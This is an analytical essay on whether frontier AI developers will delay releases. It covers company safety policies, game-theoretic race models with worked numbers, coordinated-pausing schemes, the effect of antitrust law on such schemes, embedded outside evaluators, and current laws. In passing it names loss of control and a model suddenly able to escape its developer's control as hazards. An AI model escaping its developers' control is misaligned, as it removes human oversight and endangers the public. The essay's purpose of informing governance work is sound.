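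Anthropic's main reason for the change is that risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is close to Tan's saviour premium, and it is only as strong as the belief that Anthropic is safer than the rivals that would overtake it. The argument is also much stronger against a one-year pause than a six-week one, which would end before most rivals could take advantage of it.

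*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes another reason. Under the old policy, reaching a higher danger threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This is a flaw in promises that a company enforces on itself, but the new clause has a similar flaw, because Anthropic can escape the duty to delay by deciding that its lead is no longer significant.

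After readers questioned the February text of its policy, Anthropic clarified in April that it can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. The current version adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic can therefore still choose to wait alone, but rivals and the public can't rely on it to do so.

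### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's default is the opposite. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the same safeguards whether or not OpenAI is ahead. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI attaches four conditions to this adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also need to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

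The argument for relaxing safeguards is that one company's strict safeguards prevent less harm once customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a particular cyberattack, OpenAI's refusal to give the same instructions protects few people. The argument is poor for safeguards against loss of control, because two poorly controlled models are more dangerous than one.

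The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). One danger is that two companies with similar clauses could each relax in response to the other. OpenAI's fourth condition should slow such a spiral, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the same revision, concludes that even without the clause the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it leaves the level of assurance largely unsettled.

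Still, OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one useful way. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released a dangerous system, which outsiders can check, and it has to announce that it is using it. Anthropic's duty to delay can end as soon as the company stops believing that its lead is significant. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so its terms may change.

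### Waiting without an obligation

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single company would mainly change who was in the lead, according to Quartz (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules.

Yet both companies then waited without a promise from the other. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

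These decisions fit the conditions for waiting alone fairly well. Both companies had older models to sell, and both could expect an accident to hurt them directly. Anthropic's six-week delay was also shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American developers. Neither company has yet kept waiting after a rival clearly overtook it. If Anthropic extends its delay in January and a competitor pulls ahead, its policy will not require it to keep waiting.

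## When would rival developers wait together?

Two developers can both race even if each would prefer that both wait. Suppose companies A and B must each choose whether to wait or race without knowing what the other will do. The table shows their scores for the four outcomes, with A's score first.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer B waits, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both waited. Economists call this the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these scores to set out the case for racing, then argues against it.

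*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed. Their answers show that they prefer everyone waiting to everyone racing, but they don't show whether either would race if the other waited. Models of AI races differ most on this second point.

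### How many rivals there are, and what they know

An early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), considers *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

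Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of finishing first rises by *ε*/*µ*, and finishing ahead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* of risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

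or full safety if this is above 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to fear from a danger that arises only if it wins.

The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with *µ* = 2. At this value, the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as abandoning safety altogether.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
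|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has no other way to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the danger too, but they reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut safety in this case and the best of five is seldom weak.

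The teams in this model choose once, so they can use information to decide how much to gamble, but not to check whether a rival is holding back and respond if it isn't. Real developers release several AI models a year and watch each other closely, so a model in which teams can respond to each other is more realistic, at least until some final step that decides the race.

### A race against a safety threshold

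*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents what safety research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the basic model, firms immediately deploy whatever they develop, so slowing development also delays release.

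A firm's profit grows by a proportion *α* for each unit of its own progress and shrinks by a smaller proportion *β* for each unit of its rival's. If both race, each firm's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β* a year. If both pace themselves to the threshold, it grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but without danger. With a discount rate of *r* and a constant hazard of *λ* a year above the threshold, the value of each plan, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is

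racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

The hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm that might not exist next year values next year's profit less.

With the invented values *r* = 0.15, *α* − *β* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.6, pacing is worth 1/0.09, or 11.1 years of current profit. If the hazard is 0.02 a year, racing is worth 1/0.07, or 14.3 years, and both firms prefer to race. If the hazard is 0.06, racing is worth 1/0.11, or 9.1 years, and both prefer to pace. The two plans are worth the same at a hazard of 0.04.

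If the hazard is below 0.04, neither firm wants to slow down even if the other would. The firms therefore don't have a coordination problem, and even a perfectly enforced agreement would not help, because neither would sign it. A hazard just under 0.04 means about a one in three chance of disaster within ten years, which the firms accept because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

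### When pacing is an equilibrium

That both firms would gain from pacing does not mean that they will pace. For that, pacing has to be an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing its own while the other keeps to its strategy. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs. With a constant hazard, they are

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

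The upper cutoff depends on *α*. If *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.1, the cutoffs are 0.04 and 0.08.

| Hazard a year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 11.1 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 11.1 | Pacing only |

The troubling case is a hazard of 0.06, where both firms would be better off pacing but may both race. A year of racing produces 0.4 more units of progress than a year of pacing. If both firms race, each firm's profit ends up 4 percent higher (0.4 × 0.1), which is not worth a 6 percent hazard. But if a leader slows down alone, its profit ends up 8 percent lower (0.4 × 0.2) because its rival progresses as before, and avoiding a 6 percent hazard is not worth that much. If the firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't even avoid the hazard, since the rival passes the threshold anyway.

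Each firm's best choice at 0.06 therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, so public statements could matter in this range. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the frontier. If all of them would gain from pacing, such statements could help each to expect restraint from the others. If the hazard they perceive is below the lower cutoff, they lose nothing by making the same statements, which then give no indication of what the companies will do.

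### What the leader does

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader may first race some distance above the threshold, but then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. If the leader is exactly at the threshold, it advances at speed *g* until its rival catches up, and then both pace.

This means the leader gives up its lead. Suppose it is at the threshold, half a year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. The rival gains 0.4 units a year, so it catches up after 15 months. With a hazard of 0.06 and the other numbers above, the leader would give up a lead of up to about 2.7 years, because its restraint leads to permanent pacing. It would not do so against a rival that would never slow down. In one of the paper's own examples, a leader facing such a rival earns slightly less by pacing until the rival catches up than by racing at once (0.3396 against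 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit).

The firms also race if their models are already too far ahead of safety. Two equally advanced firms above the threshold have to pause until the threshold rises to their level, and existing models stay dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 0.06, the firms would wait up to about 22 months for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 0.10, they would wait up to almost four years. If today's models are already too advanced for their tests and safeguards, as the evidence on evaluations suggests, companies may be willing to wait only while the gap is fairly small.

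### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Firms give up less by pacing when safety progress is faster, because they can move faster while staying safe. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs shrink towards zero as *g* approaches 1, and for any given hazard, racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* is close enough to 1.

The result changes if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When *g* is close to 1, a racing firm pulls ahead of safety very slowly, so it gains little over a pacing firm but also faces little danger for a long time. Because the gain and the danger shrink together, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* gets to 1.

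Suppose, in the example, that each year of full-speed work beyond the threshold adds *κ* (kappa) to the yearly hazard. When *g* is 0.6, racing is an equilibrium for any *κ* up to about 0.036. As *g* approaches 1, that limit falls, but only to 0.01. Funding safety research therefore makes mutual restraint more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The benefit is greatest if crossing the threshold is immediately dangerous, as it might be if a model suddenly became able to escape its developer's control.

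From the same calculation, Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance but doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. When the hazard grows, a firm that cares about profits ten years from now worries more about where the race leads than one that needs money this year.

### Hidden capabilities

Rivals may not know how capable a company's unreleased models are. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model with a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the company deploys it.

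To sustain pacing, each firm plans to pace until it finds that the other has cheated, and then to race forever. A firm that cheats can race for the whole lag *L* before the other notices, which gives it a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). With a lag of six months and *g* = 0.6, that is 0.2 units, or about ten weeks of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap, so the cheater keeps the extra profit until a disaster happens. Cheating is therefore more tempting when the lag is longer.

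Solving the paper's equation with the example's numbers gives the longest lag at which pacing still holds.

| Hazard a year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.042 | 7 months |
| 0.045 | 17 months |
| 0.050 | 3 years |
| 0.060 | 7 years |
| 0.080 or more | Any |

By these figures, a half-year lag, as with GPT-4, would stop the firms from pacing together only if the hazard were barely above the lower cutoff. Secrecy therefore seems a smaller obstacle than the firms' low estimate of the danger, though different profit figures could change this. Shortening the lag, for example by letting outside evaluators report on internal models, helps most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing.

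These results are less reliable for the most capable AI models because they assume that hidden capabilities produce neither profit nor danger until deployment. METR's findings about agents inside AI companies suggest that an unreleased model can already be dangerous, and it can also benefit its developer by speeding up research. A secret race could then cause a disaster before any rival could discover the race and respond. Cheating would be somewhat less attractive because the cheater would also face the danger sooner, but faster research would make it more attractive.

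Information about rivals has opposite effects in the two models. In the one by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks, while Fudenberg and Koh find that openness makes restraint easier. The difference comes from whether firms have time to respond to each other. A firm that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners if the race is about to end. In a race that goes on for years, it can also see when the rival has slowed down, which makes it safer to slow down itself. Openness is therefore probably useful now, but it could become harmful if developers came to believe that the next model would decide the race.

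### Trust and the wish to stop second

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two Fudenberg and Koh models, examines firms that can stop only once, and permanently. Danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where, with its rival standing still, the proportional gain in profit from further progress would be smaller than the hazard. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

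If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain in this model. Each firm would also rather stop second, because it gains a little more technology after the other has stopped.

Cooperation also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If each is fairly sure of this, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make cooperation harder, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Cooperation becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough that a firm also loses little by stopping first.

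A race between two states has the same problem. In Gan's model, both states racing remains an equilibrium even when both would gain from a pause.

### Two arguments about states

Unlike companies, governments worry little about bankruptcy and a great deal about a rival's military dominance. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would still pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

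Each state in the model either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which causes a catastrophe with 15 percent probability if it wins. Racing also makes winning more likely. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms both states by *C*, which may be much larger than 1. Uncertainty about the technology, *σ* (sigma), determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

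Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival does, and above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these threshold values.

| Assumptions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
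| Loser keeps some benefit (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When *C* is below both thresholds, the states race (Preemption). When it is above both, they pause (Safe Harmony). When it is between the two, each state pauses only if it expects the other to (Trust).

A state needs less trust in its rival when *C*, the ratio of how bad it considers a catastrophe to how good it considers victory, is higher. In the winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, a state with *C* = 2 should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to do the same. This threshold falls to 48 percent at *C* = 3 and 20 percent at *C* = 5.

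Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both made the same choice. It would still probably win if it paused, whatever its rival did. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent by racing against a paused leader, and will do so if *C* is below about 3.9. In this model, a large lead gives the leader less reason to race and the laggard more.

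Whether a state waits therefore depends on how bad it thinks catastrophe is compared with losing. A government that saw a rival's victory as no better than its own destruction would have a *C* of zero and would race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

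Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments then set up. These are good evidence that concern has spread but weak evidence about *C*, because a government can fund a safety institute and still fear its rival more than an accident. Roussel and colleagues themselves conclude that competition still dominates.

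Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case by revising the scores in the prisoner's dilemma. They first lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and adds other dangers, such as nuclear instability. This change alone does not remove the dilemma, because each side still does better by racing.

They then lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. A state that builds AGI first may not be able to dominate rivals that are only slightly behind, and those rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. The revised table is as follows.

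| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A now scores 3 whether it races or waits, so racing is no longer always better. But racing is still better if B races, so with these scores, even a slight suspicion that B will race is enough to make A race. According to the paper, only the order of the scores matters, but its conclusion requires racing alone and waiting together to score exactly the same. If racing alone scored 3.1, the original dilemma would return.

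Their argument is more convincing when it goes beyond the table and considers how a state's own choice affects what its rival does. Suppose B would race with a probability of 80 percent if A races, but only 30 percent if A holds back. A then expects a payoff of 1.4 from racing and 2.1 from waiting. In mid-2025 they thought that the United States and China were not yet in a true race, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and talent still moved between the countries. If they were right, a state that started racing out of fear of a rival could prompt the other to race.

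Both papers reject the view that racing is always in a state's interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they note that extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory, which would favour waiting even then. Roussel and colleagues quantify that possibility, but in their model each state chooses only once, so neither can influence the other by going first. A state that could show restraint for a few months and watch the response would have a better option than either of those in the model.

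### Who the models leave out

Most of these models have only two players, and those that allow more make strong assumptions. In *Racing to Ruin*, the limit on how far firms go also holds for larger groups, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and stop in turn. But this requires every firm to notice every stop immediately. A leading American developer today has to consider several domestic rivals and Chinese companies, and it cannot observe the internal work of most of them.

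The models also assume that the players agree about the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms know the hazard and exactly where the safety threshold is. In reality, nobody can measure either, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

Disagreement about the hazard matters more as the number of developers grows, because the most optimistic one can start the race. Suppose the true hazard is 0.06, so every developer would gain from pacing, but each has a 10 percent chance of estimating it below 0.04 and therefore preferring to race. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one prefers racing is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five. Shared evidence about dangerous behaviour could therefore do more than promises to keep developers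 from racing, because it would bring their estimates closer together.

Finally, the firms in these models hold back because a disaster would cost them their future profits. A new company that is running out of money has few future profits to protect, and in the model with a rising hazard, its impatience also makes racing more attractive. None of these models includes such a company's need to raise more money.

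In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, such an entrant does no harm while it is below the threshold, where it would race in equilibrium anyway. It does harm if it reaches the threshold and keeps racing. By then, a leader that began half a year ahead would have spent 15 months pacing. It would have gained 15 months without danger and as much safety progress as a racing firm makes in nine months, but it would have no lead left and no way to make the entrant stop.

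## Can agreements or laws make developers wait?

A developer that slows down cannot make its rivals do the same. An agreement could bind every company that signed it, and a law could bind those that refused to sign. By December 2026, the leading American developers had signed a voluntary accord on outside evaluation and several governments had passed laws on frontier AI, but very few of these measures could delay a release.

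### Coordinated pausing

The idea of a shared pause that starts when a model fails a safety test goes back to Alaga and Schuett, who set out a five-step scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
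4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once the safeguards meet a set standard.

Suppose one company's model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company stops work on the model, and its rivals stop work on models likely to gain the same ability. If researchers find that removing certain papers from the training data solves the problem, every developer adopts the fix and resumes work. The company that found the danger doesn't fall behind its rivals, so it has less reason to hide a bad result than if it had to pause alone.

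The scheme has four versions. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and developers face only public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance on when they will pause. In the third, they share a single auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

False alarms would be expensive because one failed test stops every developer. If five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of at least one needless pause is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Requiring a second laboratory to confirm each failure would cut this to about 0.8 percent if the two laboratories' errors were independent. Real laboratories would probably share some methods and mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

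Parts of the scheme exist today. Companies test their models and sometimes pause after a bad result, as OpenAI did in September 2026. But no working arrangement makes rivals stop when one developer's model fails a test.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research if that became necessary. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on his blog thezvi, and stresses that the employees were asking for the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown.

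In an early count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. These shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI, thought the letter was far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close the bridge immediately.

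*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further that September and proposed slowing down in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

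Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down later rather than earlier, but it depends on companies using the time for that research.

Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators on the same terms. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

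Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as including a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord matters because it includes Meta and xAI, which had shown less interest in slowing down than Anthropic and OpenAI. But it is voluntary, and a company that lets auditors in does not promise to wait for their approval, so Google, Meta and xAI had no duty under the accord to match the delays at Anthropic and OpenAI.

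According to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, those two companies also kept launching frontier models after September, saying they meant to slow down rather than stop.

### Competition law

Competition law normally bars companies that sell competing products from agreeing to hold them back. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to release nothing before June, their customers would have to wait for better models, and both companies could find it easier to keep prices high. A good motive does not automatically make such an agreement legal. Alaga and Schuett regarded competition law as an especially serious obstacle to their scheme.

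Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver, a promise not to treat specified cooperation as illegal. Constantin adds that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a similar waiver. An American waiver would not bind European authorities, so they might still challenge an agreement that it covered.

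Companies may not need an antitrust waiver for all joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller describes four existing routes and argues that they leave more room for such work than the debate suggests. One tool in American law is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter gives companies some reassurance, but customers and states can still sue.

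The legal risk also depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing test results does customers very little harm, whereas fixing launch dates directly limits what they can buy. Coordinated pausing carries a risk between the two, because the companies would agree on a test rather than a date, but a failed test would still keep several products off the market. A narrow waiver could permit such pauses. It would require an official to attend the companies' meetings, forbid any discussion of prices, and expire after a year unless the government renewed it.

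A law requiring each company to wait would avoid most of this problem, because rivals would not need to make an agreement.

### Checking that a pause is real

Each company needs some assurance that its rivals are also waiting. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verification and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most developed example. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of how Anthropic's models are built. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to speak to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on alignment,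 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is conducting a narrower review and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle level of access, in which evaluators would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without permission.

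These terms are better than the companies first wanted. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that the access still falls short of the "employee-like" access the companies promised, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. He seems right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its October study of research speed, a study that bears directly on whether the company should slow down.

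The team of six METR evaluators is also very small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. LinkedIn listed about 5,600 Anthropic employees in July 2026, or roughly 930 for each METR evaluator.

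Team size matters less for checking a pause in pretraining than for judging every risk in the company, because pretraining uses so much computing that a few people with the right records could detect it. They would need a list of all the computing capacity the company owns or rents, and could compare the company's logs with its suppliers' bills. A large block of unexplained computing would be good evidence that the company hadn't paused pretraining.

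Smaller experiments are harder to judge. Anthropic has continued some of its research during its current delay, and evaluators would have to decide whether an experiment was ordinary research or preparation for the postponed run. This is more difficult because of the rule that keeps evaluators away from model architecture. Companies could reduce the problem by stating before a pause how much computing they will use for experiments and letting evaluators check the total.

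Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic says they should not own shares in the company they examine, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers. Unless a regulator appoints the evaluator, a company that dislikes critical reports could look for a more lenient one. Even an independent evaluator can only report that a company has broken a voluntary promise, so someone else must have the power to act on the report.

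### Rivals who stay out

Voluntary agreements are weakest against companies that never join or that leave when they fall behind. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's November essay, summarises his view that one company breaking its commitments is enough to put the public at risk. His remedy for American companies is a law that covers all of them.

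An American law would not cover Chinese developers, who could catch up during a delay. Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* reports that President Trump made this objection in September, saying that a slowdown would endanger America's lead. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead in other ways. He wants to block shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres elsewhere, and do more to stop rivals from copying models or stealing their weights. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he supports three export-control bills, which lawmakers were trying to add to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of 2026.

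Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, so he finds the objection even weaker. If the United States is 6 to 12 months ahead, one delay of 60 to 90 days would use up at most half its lead, but repeated delays could use up all of it unless export controls also slowed China down.

However, export controls may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which responded to Amodei's September plan by accusing him of trying to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". If the Chinese government believed this, it would have little reason to ask its own developers to wait. The White House accord doesn't commit Chinese companies either, because all six signatories are American.

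The two governments have taken a smaller step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. The hotline could one day be used to warn other developers of a dangerous result, which is the third step of coordinated pausing. But neither government has promised that its companies would stop work after such a warning.

### What existing laws can stop

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the clearest power over releases. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

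For a company with $67 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. This is a serious threat, but it's only about half of what a six-week delay might cost a company of that size. The Act also doesn't make developers wait for the Commission's approval, so officials may act only after a model is on sale. A company that withdrew its model from Europe could still sell it elsewhere.

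California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report on their new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Officials cannot use the law to block a release, but they can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A company that committed to delays in its framework would therefore have some legal reason to wait.

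The reason is weak, though, since Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can also choose what to put in the document. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it can make broader promises in the policy than it makes to the state in the framework.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. Such laws give officials and researchers better evidence about AI risks, which could help them decide when a delay is necessary, but the laws do not require developers to delay.

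Federal rules on testing are even weaker. The executive order Trump signed in June 2026 continues the voluntary approach of earlier administrations, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Companies can choose whether to give the government early access to their frontier models. A draft had proposed 90 days for the government's review, but the final order cut this to 30 after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

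The government can still stop a model with laws written for other purposes. Export controls, for example, led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline that month (Masnick, 2026).

Ordinary liability law may also encourage developers to wait, because victims can sue a company whose carelessness harmed them. Amodei wants victims to keep that right even when the company has complied with every new safety rule. But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and no court could make a company pay for more than a small part of a global catastrophe.

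### Proposals for a stronger law

In June 2026, Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which regulators can ground until they are safe. Outside testers would check models trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

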